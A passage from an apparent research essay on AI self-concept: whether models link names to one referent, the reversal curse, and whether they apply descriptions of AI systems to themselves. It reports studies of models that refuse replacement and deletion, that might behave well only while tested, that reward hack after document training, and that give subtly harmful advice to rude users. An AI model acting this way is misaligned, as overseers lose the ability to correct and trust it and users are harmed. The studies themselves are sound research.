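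The correction test also depends on whether the identity is in the prompt or the weights. If the prompt says "You are Model K", that statement has to stay, with the correction after it, because deleting it would remove the information from the model and make the test uninformative. If the identity is in the weights, researchers can put the correction in the prompt or train the network on it. A correction in the prompt might fail only because the training outweighed one sentence.

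Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained identities into the weights of five models, using 1,200 short question-and-answer exchanges for each of several ideas of what "I" refers to. They filtered out any exchange that expressed a preference or a goal. One version learned that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them existed. That version refused to let someone replace and delete its weights 45 percentage points more often than models without this training did, while its refusal rate for other changes moved by no more than 12 points.

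When asked whether it should be shut down and its work handed to another system, the same version agreed 74% of the time if the other system was an exact copy and 18% if it was unrelated. This is roughly what one would expect if the model applied the identity it had learned, since its weights survive in the copy. But the training data had already specified what would count as its end, so the model needed to transfer less than the Model K test requires. Hao and Ho also gave the models only hypothetical choices, with no tools for acting on them, and didn't test what happened when someone denied the identity.

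### Is the model only playing Model K?

Role-play could pass all six tests, because "You are Model K" could also be an instruction to play a part. People often begin a prompt with a line like "You are a statistician" because they want the model to write as a statistician would, not to believe that it is one. An actor playing Model K would say it was trained in Tartu, save its files in "heron", and stop when the director said that someone else had the part.

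How serious this objection is depends on what else a model does besides role-play. Berger and Dung (2026) distinguish several views in *Mask or Mind?*. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that everything a chatbot says is role-play, with no real speaker behind the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026) holds that users talk to an "Assistant", something like a character in a story that the network writes. Others assume that a model plays a role in some situations and acts on its own beliefs and goals in others. The objection is clearest on this last view. If everything is role-play, the model accepts "You are Model K" in the same way as it accepts anything else about itself.

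Researchers could test for a temporary role by telling the model "Stop any role-play and answer as yourself", without denying that it is Model K. A model that was only playing a role should stop using the four facts, while one that had accepted the identity should continue. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) shows how easily a model can drop a role, with an example in which a model told to be a statistician still said, when asked, that it was a large language model.

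Lehr and colleagues also told their models to be neutral and unbiased, assuming that a model that was only following instructions would then drop its preference. In decisions such as rating job candidates, the models favored the option connected with their assigned identity 65.6% of the time without this instruction and 64.9% of the time with it. This shows that the preference is hard to remove by instruction, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because a model could be playing a ChatGPT that tries to be neutral and fails.

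The facts about Model K suggest a further test, though it can't fully rule out role-play. An actor playing someone who is bad at multiplication might get the answer wrong on purpose, while a system that took the weakness to be its own and wanted the right answer would use the calculator. But an actor playing a conscientious Model K would use it too. Berger and Dung see this as a general problem, since the better a system is at role-play, the more it behaves like the character. They add that examining the network's internals may not settle the matter either, because the network might represent a character's beliefs in much the same way as its own.

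There is some evidence that a model's answers about its identity can change without much change in what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports experiments in which models played historical figures such as Darwin. With a detailed prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model always answered questions about its identity in character. But a truth probe showed little change in how the model represented claims the figure would have believed that are now known to be false.

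Training the model on answers in character moved these claims only 0.05 of the way from false to true. A more thorough method of character training moved them 0.12 of the way, and the model then defended such claims 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14%. These probes measure what the model represents but don't show what drives its behavior. The claims were also about the world rather than the speaker. A version for Model K would use "I was trained in Tartu" and add an intervention to test what drives behavior.

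### What would be at the other end

Linking a file about Model K to the system itself requires the system to have a SELF file. As defined for people, a SELF file takes in information from first-person channels and directly guides action. In a language model, such channels might include the record of what it has written and the results of its own attempts to use tools. The mark that Li and colleagues found could help sort this information, but sorting messages within one conversation does not amount to keeping a file.

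*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a model's "I" doesn't refer to the model, but to whatever is likely in the context. When researchers asked one model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning. If "I" always worked this way, "You are Model K" would affect what "I" referred to only in that context. However, asking for a diary entry invites fiction, so this is weak evidence about what a model does when completing a task.

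A SELF file would have to keep some information as the context changed. If the model had learned that it couldn't open spreadsheets, this should affect its plans whether it was writing code, playing a game or answering to a new name. The blogger anotherpanacea suggests in *What "I" Means, Technically* that a system would need a lasting identifier, a sense of time, a memory of its actions, and a model of how its outputs affect what happens later. Part of this could be outside the network, since some AI systems already read and write their own records.

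The file should also give the system grounds to reject an identity. *role playing vs self modelling* compares a model that plays an AI assistant with one that plays John F. Kennedy. The "Kennedy" will keep encountering programming problems and Python interpreters, which make no sense for a president in the 1960s, whereas the assistant will find roughly what it expects. Similarly, Model K goes offline at 6 p.m., so if the system is still running when the clock shows 6:30, it should begin to doubt that it is Model K, much as Elwood could have doubted that he was Fritchey if he had remembered being somewhere else during the battle.

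Some philosophers would say this looks for more than is needed. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to them. Berger and Dung explain that this requires only that attributing beliefs to the entities helps make sense of their behavior. Chalmers also thinks that a system that never drops a character realizes that character rather than merely playing it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) makes a related case about two friends who play a queen and a bard. We can best predict what the bard will do by considering what he believes and wants, so by this standard he is at least a plausible candidate for having a mind.

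On such a view, being Model K consists only of talking and acting as Model K throughout a conversation. "You are Model K" would then put a name on the only file there was, rather than join two files, and the system couldn't be wrong about whom the name stood for.

The correction could help decide between these views. Suppose the system fails to open a spreadsheet and saves a report while it takes itself to be Model K. Someone then tells it that Model K is another system. If it still treats the failed attempt and the saved report as its own, and gives up only Tartu, the multiplication problem, the folder rule and the 6 p.m. shutdown, then it had a record of itself separate from the one for Model K. If it now says that Model K saved the report, it probably had no separate record. A defender of the opposing view could reply that a new character has read the conversation and claimed the old one's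 actions. To answer that, researchers would have to show that the system distinguishes its own actions from facts about Model K even when the conversation doesn't label them.

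## Do language models join two names for one thing?

A model can't join its facts about Model K to a SELF file unless it can join two bodies of information at all. That general ability is easier to study with two names for something else, such as a sports team or a drug, because researchers don't have to decide whether the model has a SELF file or is only playing a part.

### Names that cluster together

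Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, asked whether a model's activations are alike when different names stand for the same thing. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 160,000 sentences, with labels showing what each name stood for:

1. They gave the model each sentence twice in a row and recorded its activations at the second occurrence of the name. These models read from left to right, so at the first occurrence they don't yet have the rest of the sentence.
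2. They reduced each recording to 20 numbers, because with thousands of numbers even random data can look well separated.
3. For each thing, such as Joe Biden, they found the center of all its mentions and checked how well the cluster around that center matched the full set. A score of 1 meant a perfect match.

The models scored 0.8–0.9 at separating things that share a name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. They scored 0.66–0.8 at grouping different names for one thing. In the smaller Llama 2, the grouping score rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 by the eighth layer, so the network was using context and not just spelling. It did worse when the names had little in common, scoring 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also called Taugrés.

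We would expect clusters like these if the model had linked the names, but also if it had only associated them. Two names for one team occur in similar sentences, about the same players and matches, so a network that learns to predict words from their context will tend to give them similar activations. It may still not apply a fact it learned under one name to the other. The second step also finds whatever best separates things the researchers have already labeled, so, like a probe, it may pick out a distinction the network doesn't use.

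Sakata and colleagues also asked the smaller Llama 2 when organizations were founded and where they had their headquarters, using several names for each organization. The model gave its most common answer 71% of the time when an organization's names were similar, but only 39% of the time when they were dissimilar.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, did this on a larger scale, asking 13 models for nearly 15,000 facts using different names for the same subject. Changes in spelling or punctuation made little difference, but aliases and abbreviations often changed whether the answer was right. One model correctly said that David Guetta was a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes a model answered correctly only when the question used the less common name.

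The names weren't completely separate either, since accuracy under one name often depended on how much training text there was about the person under all their names. But these results can't show whether models use identities they have learned, because a model that never learned that Jack Back is David Guetta has no reason to give the same answer for both.

How the training text refers to people may matter as well. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a version of Wikipedia in which they had linked names, aliases and pronouns to the things they referred to. Among facts that appeared often, those the model got right had appeared somewhat more often with explicit names, and less often with expressions like "he" or "the 47th president". This is only a correlation, but it suggests that models don't always store a fact stated with a pronoun together with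 the facts stated with the name.

### The reversal curse

A model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't name Mary's husband. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this failure, known as the reversal curse, in 2023. Researchers often summarize it by saying that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the curse also affects relations other than identity. For example, a model that has learned that Tom's wife is Mary may be unable to name Mary's husband. Tom and Mary are two people, so the model hasn't failed to link two files on one person. The curse matters here mainly because one proposed explanation is that the model has two representations of Tom and doesn't connect them.

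Wang and Sun call this a binding problem, a term from neuroscience for the question of how a brain or network combines scattered information about one thing. In their account, the network uses one representation in its lower layers to read a name and another in its upper layers to produce it. Training on the sentence about Tom's wife connects Tom in the lower layers to Mary in the upper ones, but answering the reverse question requires a connection from Mary in the lower layers to Tom in the upper ones.

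As described earlier, ordinary networks could reverse facts when each person had a single symbol. Wang and Sun then made the task more realistic, and tried to remove the obstacles one at a time:

1. They gave each person a two-part name, with ten people sharing each part, as people share first and last names. Ordinary networks now reversed none of the test facts, however many layers they had.
2. They changed what the network had to predict. Instead of producing a name, it had to predict the representation that its own lower layers form when they read that name. This design is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It gives the network the same representation of Tom whether it is reading about him or predicting him, and it could now reverse many facts.
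3. They made the networks deeper and had more people share each part of a name. Both changes hurt performance, and with 20 people per part, some of the deeper networks fell almost to zero.
4. They added a memory layer, which gives each name something close to its own storage slot. This helped a lot, but only in combination with the JEPA design. Ordinary networks with a memory layer still failed.

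The third result points to a second problem, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. Suppose that two people's names produce activity patterns α and β in the layer that forms their representations. A training step then moves the first person's representation in the direction needed to learn that person's own facts, in proportion to α·α, and in the direction needed to learn the second person's facts, in proportion to α·β. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), these products are 2 and 1, so training on the second person's facts moves the first person's representation half as far as equally strong training on the first person's facts.

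These experiments support the binding explanation, at least for small networks and invented people. But the remedy connects two representations of a person under one name, which is closer to keeping a single file than to linking two. The memory layer might even make linking harder, because it relies on every name belonging to a different person. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the layer would interfere with learning if two names stood for the same thing.

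Other ways of overcoming the reversal curse don't necessarily give the model a single record. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words in sentences. BERT-Large, an older model, could then reverse 86% of the facts about invented celebrities that it had seen in only one direction, and Gemma 3 4B could reverse 45%. Neither could reverse any if the training never required it to fill in the name that answers the reversed question.

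Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent change from one to the other. The models seem to have stored the two directions separately. If so, a model could pass a test of whether facts transfer in both directions by using two associations. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the association in one direction and see whether the other changed too.

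### An identity hidden in a training recipe

One attempt to overcome the curse comes close to testing for a link, although its designers don't describe it that way. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, gave a small Llama model further training on 100 made-up couples. For each couple, it learned three things:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
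- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

They then asked the model who Bob's wife was. It answered correctly about half the time, compared with almost never when it had learned only that Alice's husband was Bob.

The first statement is an identity, because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" refer to the same man. The second gives a fact about him using the description "Alice's husband". To answer the question, the model has to apply that fact to the name "Bob", just as the student of Roman history had to apply "bald" to Tully.

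Association could also explain this result. Training on the second statement makes the model more likely to answer questions about wives with a woman's name, and "Alice" is the one that has appeared most often with "Bob". Researchers could check by replacing the first statement with "The name of Alice's neighbor is Bob". A model relying on association might still answer "Alice", but one relying on the identity should not.

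Accuracy also depended on the length of the names in tokens, the words or parts of words that models process. It was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers, but fell to about 10% for names with three tokens. So even if this is a link, the model doesn't form it reliably.

### Recognizing a molecule without using what is known about it

A better test would first check that the model can identify the two names as belonging to the same thing. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, did this with 896 drugs. Each drug has an ordinary name, such as aspirin, and a SMILES string, a code that describes its atoms and bonds. Saadi and Wang asked seven models about each drug using either the name or the string.

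When asked for a condition that a drug treats, ChemDFM, a 14-billion-parameter chemistry model, answered correctly 38.8% of the time from the name but only 2.1% from the string. It did better with the string on questions about structure. It could tell whether a molecule contained a benzene ring 94.6% of the time from the string and 76.7% from the name. All seven models showed this pattern.

The model usually failed to recognize the drugs from their strings, but it correctly produced the names of 62 of them. Of these 62, it correctly stated what 25 treated when the prompt gave the name, but only 2 when the prompt gave the string. Like some of Anderson's participants, it failed to use an identity that was available to it.

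This is good evidence of a missing link, but it comes mostly from one model. A smaller version of ChemDFM recognized 72 drugs and gave the right use for 14 by name and 6 by string, a much smaller gap. The other models could name hardly any drugs. Saadi and Wang also used an easier test, in which a model had to pick the right name over a wrong one three times. Every model showed a large gap on this test, but a model would pass on about 112 drugs (one in eight) by guessing, and one model passed on only 240.

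When the prompt gave the name next to the string, the models recovered 92–99% of the accuracy they had lost. They may have answered from the name alone, without linking it to the string, and another experiment suggests that they did. Saadi and Wang paired one molecule's string with another's name. Asked what the molecule was, ChemDFM gave the wrong name from the prompt 85.5% of the time, and it largely answered questions about medical use from that name too. But it answered questions about benzene rings from the string. It was using information about two different molecules, often without detecting the conflict.

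Saadi and Wang also used activation patching. They took the model's state at the end of a question that used the drug's name and copied it into the same question with the string in place of the name. This restored the right answer, but copying from a question about a drug with a different use did not. This shows that the copied state was enough to produce the answer, but not that it carried the drug's identity, because the state might already contain the answer by the end of the question. Copying from a different drug with the same use would help to settle this. If that also restored the answer, the state would probably be carrying the use and not the identity.

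### Does a corrected fact reach the other name?

If two names lead to one record, changing a fact under one name should also change it under the other. Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights often test for this. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who Prince's sibling is, then asking the model about the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson. A related benchmark, *UniEdit* (2025), tests whether a model can tell that two descriptions refer to the same thing. But the molecule example shows that a model may recognize such a match and still not use it.

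Saadi and Wang used two methods to edit each of four models so that it gave a false use for a drug when asked about the drug by name. They then asked about the same drug by string. An edit can also make a model give the new answer for unrelated drugs, so they subtracted how often that happened.

The edit reliably carried over to the string in only two of the eight cases. The largest transfer was in Llama 3.1 8B, edited with a method called ROME. It gave the drug's new use 44% of the time when prompted with the name and 21% when prompted with the string. It also gave that use 8% of the time for unrelated drugs, so the transfer was 13 percentage points (21 minus 8). In the other case, the transfer was 3.5 points. When the prompt included both the name and the string, the models often gave the edited answer.

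They then tried to train the model to treat the string and the name as the same molecule. For each molecule, they used two copies of one model. The first copy received the string and the words "known as", followed by the name. The second received only the string, and learned to continue general phrases about the molecule as the first copy did. The training didn't include the test questions or their answers. Afterward, ChemDFM could retrieve an average of 0.87 facts per molecule from the string, up from 0.05. These included what the drug treats and which molecule in the body it acts on.

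This comes closer to a stored link than anything else Saadi and Wang tried, because information about the identity made several kinds of fact available at once. But the training may have copied facts instead. If the first copy's continuations mentioned what the drug was for, the second copy could have learned that directly, much as Anderson thought people copy facts from one record to another. Researchers could test this by editing the model after this training so that it associates the drug's name with a new use. The string should lead to the new use if the model stored a link, but would still lead to the old one if the facts were copied.

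### Combining facts the model learned separately

To answer "Was Tully bald?", a model that has stored "Tully is Cicero" still has to combine it with "Cicero was bald." Researchers call this a two-hop question. They usually test models on relations other than identity, and don't let them write out the intermediate step. For example, to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to get from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon.

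Association can also produce right answers here. One question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" just because her name often appears near that country's in the training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions where the starting point and the answer might have appeared together in that text.

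Models have improved quickly at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a blog post from around the start of 2026, gives these results for facts that models had picked up in ordinary training:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The two newer models did best when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. There is a small chance that the Gemini figures are too high, because users can't fully turn off that model's reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all three.

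Smaller models still do poorly at joining two names for one thing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly answered at least 99% of one-hop questions about birth years. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% on two-hop versions, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

Models also have more trouble combining facts they learn in additional training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts from additional training, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The Model K test would have the same difficulty if both the identity and the facts came from additional training. Failure would then be weak evidence about the self, because the same model might also fail with two names for a drug.

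In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by training a small network on invented facts. The network learned every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training examples. It could then answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop examples, but it always failed if it had learned that fact only individually.

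To test whether the network represented the thing in the middle consistently, the researchers replaced that representation with one from a different fact about the same thing. Early in training the swap ruined the answer, but later it mostly did not, and the network got better at new two-hop questions at about the same time. So the network had gradually come to represent the thing in the same way whichever fact led to it, which is part of what a file does. The remaining failures came from the upper layers, which had learned to report a second fact but not to look one up from a representation. When the researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights and ran the network twice, it could also answer the questions it had been failing.

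This solution may fail when models are trained the way language models normally are. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose middle item had never appeared in a two-hop example. Ordinary networks and some that reused their layers answered almost none. Two versions of a new design answered almost all of them when trained only to predict the answer. When the design was trained to predict every word, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

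This matters for linking because someone who accepts an identity should be able to use it with any fact, including one they have never combined with another. If the student learns that Cicero is Tully, she doesn't need to practice with the fact that he was bald before applying the identity to it.

### Identities in the prompt and in the weights

Models do much better when the facts are in the prompt. The blog post on two-hop questions also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with tables containing every fact it needed. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. When it had to recall the facts from its weights, it did worse than Opus 4.

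Part of the difference comes from the task, because a model given a table can find each answer by matching text. It could find "Tully" next to "Cicero", and then "Cicero" next to "bald", without treating "is" any differently from "resembles".

Scored against the tests for a link, the results look like this:

| Test | Closest result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts transfer | Saadi and Wang's training on "known as" | Partial pass, but it may have copied the facts |
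| Facts transfer in both directions | Wang and Sun's JEPA networks; Coda-Forno and colleagues' hidden words | Pass after special training, but for relations in general and not two names for one thing |
| Facts don't transfer without an identity | Saadi and Wang's mismatched names and strings | Fail: models rejected only 17.5–43.1% of wrong names when the molecules were similar |
| Transfer stops when someone denies the identity | None | Not tested |
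| The identity affects action | None | Not tested; it matters only for a SELF file |
| One internal state affects all of these | Saadi and Wang's patching | Unclear, because the copied state may contain the answer |

None of these experiments tested how a model responds when told that two names it had treated as equivalent belong to different things. Researchers could do this fairly easily with the drugs. After the training on "known as", they could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the string was mislabeled and was not aspirin. A model that had linked the two should stop listing aspirin's uses for the string. It should still list those uses when asked about aspirin by name, and still find the benzene ring in the string, because neither answer depended on the string being aspirin.

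## Do language models apply descriptions of a system to themselves?

A model that can connect two names for the same drug might still learn facts about a system without realizing that it is that system. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a story in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper article about Brad Pitt. If the article says that Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until he thinks, "Maybe this Brad Pitt is me!"

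Berglund and colleagues had safety tests in mind. Language models learn from text that includes articles about how companies test language models. A model that realized it was taking one of these tests could behave well until the test was over. They thought that the models of 2023 had at most a weak ability of this kind, so they tested a simpler ability that it would require, the ability to act on a description that a model had seen only in training.

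### Answering as Pangolin

The researchers invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. They trained models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", but gave no examples of Pangolin's answers. The test prompt contained Pangolin's name and a question, such as "What's the weather like today?", but didn't mention German. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, and it passed if it answered in German.

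The results depended heavily on the training text:

- With 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%. It scored 2% without any of this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring.
- With 300 paraphrases of each sentence, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it scored 17%.
- The researchers then added three more chatbots, with examples of their answers as well as descriptions, so that a model could learn how the two go together. The largest model now scored 37% with one wording of the prompt, and the smallest GPT-3 model 10%. With these examples but no paraphrases, the score was about 0%.

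The averages of 37% and 10% hide large differences between the chatbots:

| Chatbot | What it does | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 60% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 0% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% |
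| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Even the smallest models learned to state the descriptions correctly, so the harder part was acting on them.

In a harder version, the researchers also trained the models on sentences such as "Latent released Pangolin". The prompt then asked for an answer from Latent's AI assistant without naming Pangolin. The best model averaged only 9%. But with one wording, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, which they could hardly have done without combining the two facts. This ability was far from reliable, since with another wording the largest model had never answered in German even when the prompt named Pangolin.

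The role-play reading fits these experiments completely, because none of them required a model to realize that it was Pangolin. One network learned about all seven chatbots, and the researchers didn't tell it that it was any of them. The prompt then specified whose answer to give. Pitt could pass a test like this while he still had amnesia. If you asked him what Brad Pitt does every morning, he could say "He takes his medicine" without taking any. The version with Latent does require joining two descriptions of one chatbot, but this is like joining the files for "Cicero" and "Tully", and neither file has to be the model's own.

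The design still has an advantage over many later experiments because it rules out mere exposure to a description as the explanation for the network's behavior. One network learned seven descriptions, and the name in the prompt determined which one it used, so it gave calling codes when the prompt said "Aardvark".

Further training can remove this dependence on the name. Berglund and colleagues rewarded LLaMA-7B models that had learned the descriptions for their answers to a prompt that asked Pangolin for a movie review. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and an answer in German earned 10 more. After 500 training steps, the models answered in German 88% of the time. Models that had learned everything except the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to earn the bonus. But the models that did learn to answer in German then tended to do so even when the prompt named another chatbot.

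### Documents about AI systems and about Claude

More recent experiments use documents about AI systems in general, or about the model being trained, without invented names. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved well, while for others the AI systems in the synthetic documents behaved badly.

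The researchers then gave each model scenarios with a good and a bad option, such as whether to make its successor loyal to the model's own goals or its developers' goals. Models trained only on the ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. This fell to 9% with the documents about good behavior and rose to 51% with those about bad behavior. In scenarios that none of the documents about good behavior covered, those documents still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while the documents about bad behavior made no difference.

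These effects on a model's choices are large, but they don't require an identity judgment. The prompt included "You are an AI assistant", so a model could reason that AI assistants behave well and that it should answer as one of them. Similarly, if Elwood reads that all patients at the hospital get lunch at noon, he can expect lunch without finding out which soldier he is, because he only needs to know what kind of thing he is. Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" character will behave, which is close to the role-play reading.

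Documents about one named model are a better test. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used training documents about Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. The documents discussed whether Claude tends to "reward hack", which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success, but contained no demonstrations of it. Training on them could make reward hacking more or less common, depending on what they said about Claude.

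Here the facts are stored in the weights under a particular model's name, and they affect what the model does. Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary. A simpler explanation could be that training a model on many documents about reward hacking makes it more likely to do it, no matter who the documents are about. The decrease is harder to explain this way, but documents that describe any assistant as honest might also cause it.

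Training on a description can also lead a model to follow rules it has seen no examples of. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained models on documents about a charter with seven rules, then on examples of behavior that followed five of them. Models that had never seen the charter learned those five rules equally well from the examples. Training on the charter raised adherence to the other two rules from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

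A model might apply the charter to itself by noticing that it already behaves as the charter describes, much as the man at the airport noticed that he fitted the description of John Perry. But the seven rules appeared together in the documents, so training on five of them could have strengthened the other two by association.

### When the documents are about someone else

If a model adopts a trait because it takes a description to be about itself, it shouldn't adopt traits from descriptions of others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments with stories in which all the characters are human. In one, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people who give advice. In 100 of these stories, the adviser is insulted and then starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

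After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user was rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When all the stories in its training were harmless, it did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. So it had picked up a trait from people in stories that weren't about it, while still identifying itself as an AI.

The researchers then tested whose traits a model picks up by training Kimi K2.6 on stories with helpful and dismissive advisers. When someone said not to do something, the helpful advisers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. In ordinary conversations afterward, the model showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. Swapping the animals didn't change this pattern. But when prompted to be dismissive, the model mostly showed the dismissive characters'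 habit.

Even an irrelevant detail could affect whether GPT-4.1 adopted an adviser's habits. In another set of stories, the researchers left the university's name blank on an adviser's cup or sweatshirt and filled it in only at the end. The model adopted the habits of advisers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of advisers from other universities 21.7% of the time.

By the tests for a link, these results fit an association, because arbitrary facts transfer without any identity, and more of them transfer from characters who resemble the model. In most of these experiments, the model learned the stories as its own replies to requests for a story, which might have made transfer easier. But more facts also transferred from similar characters when the researchers trained a base model, which hadn't yet learned to act as an assistant, directly on the text.

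The results make it harder to interpret the effects of training on documents about AI systems. An AI assistant in a document resembles the model at least as much as a helpful person with a Yale sweatshirt does, so the model might behave like that assistant because of the resemblance alone, without applying the description to itself.

*Social Priors* (2026) reports that documents about the intentions of people who use AI, rather than about an adviser, also affect how readily models trust and cooperate. The effect persisted when the researchers tried to exclude every description of how the AI behaved. A few got through, so the researchers don't rule out that such descriptions contribute to the effect.

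Training a model on another system's first-person statements can also change its behavior. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 behaved badly after it was trained to reproduce statements that a badly behaved version of it had made about itself. Training on statements from a normal version didn't have this effect. The model may have taken the other version's "I" to mean itself. But as the researchers point out, models can also pick up traits from a closely related model's text even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. Repeating the training with the statements rewritten to be about "that model" could separate these explanations.

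A model can also apply facts about itself to other models. The training data for Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, included 940,000 prompts, of which 220 taught it who it was. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Tülu 3 sometimes said Ai2 had made other organizations' models. It had apparently learned to answer "Ai2" when someone asked who made an AI model. Its correct answer that Ai2 made it is therefore weak evidence that it knows anything about itself in particular.

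### Do models know which model they are?

A model can use documents about Claude to learn about itself only if it takes itself to be Claude. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself when used through its programming interface. They also tested four models that reason before answering: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. None gave its exact name, but they gave the right family, such as "Claude", in 314 of 320 trials.

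Newer models still sometimes misidentify themselves. In early 2026, the blog post *Some models don't identify with their official name* reported a survey of 102 models that each answered 32 prompts, such as "What is your name?", "hi" and their Chinese equivalents. More than a third claimed at least once to be a different model. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its responses and Kimi K2.5 in 39%. Kimi often said it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in answer to one Chinese question and implied it was DeepSeek in answer to another.

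The language can matter a great deal. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, which presents a vendor's own measurements, gives the share of answers in which models correctly identified themselves in ten languages:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% (Chinese) | 100% (German) |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% (English) | 100% (Korean) |
| Hy3 Preview | 1% (French) | 98% (Chinese) |

Hy3 Preview seems to have information that it can use when it is worded one way but not another. Similarly, Pierre could have caught a train to London if he had connected the city with "Londres".

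The wrong names may be signs of false links. If Kimi had linked its SELF file to a file on Claude, it should also assume, for instance, that it has Claude's limits when it plans a task, and stop assuming this once someone corrects it. The survey didn't test what models did with the wrong identity, but it included some corrections. Qwen3.5 Plus immediately accepted that it was Qwen and not a Google model. In one conversation, Kimi K2.5 said that it would be skeptical if someone told it that it wasn't Claude. In another, it said that it would have to take this seriously because it couldn't inspect its own weights.

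A model that misidentifies itself in only some conversations probably doesn't have a stable false belief about who it is. It may be completing "I am" with the name of a well-known assistant. *STEMMA* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes attempts to make models misidentify themselves, and the models that did so mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose assistants are among the best known. A commenter on the blog post adds that some models trained on text from before 2022 say they are Siri or Alexa.

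Training on another model's output could also explain why models give the wrong name for themselves. Anthropic has accused the company behind Kimi of training on Claude's answers on a large scale. If the accusation is true, Kimi may have learned both Claude's name and some of Claude's habits by imitation. Kimi would then say it is Claude and act like Claude, without either one causing the other. Researchers could check this by telling Kimi that it isn't Claude and seeing whether the habits disappear along with the name.

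### Do models know how they themselves behave?

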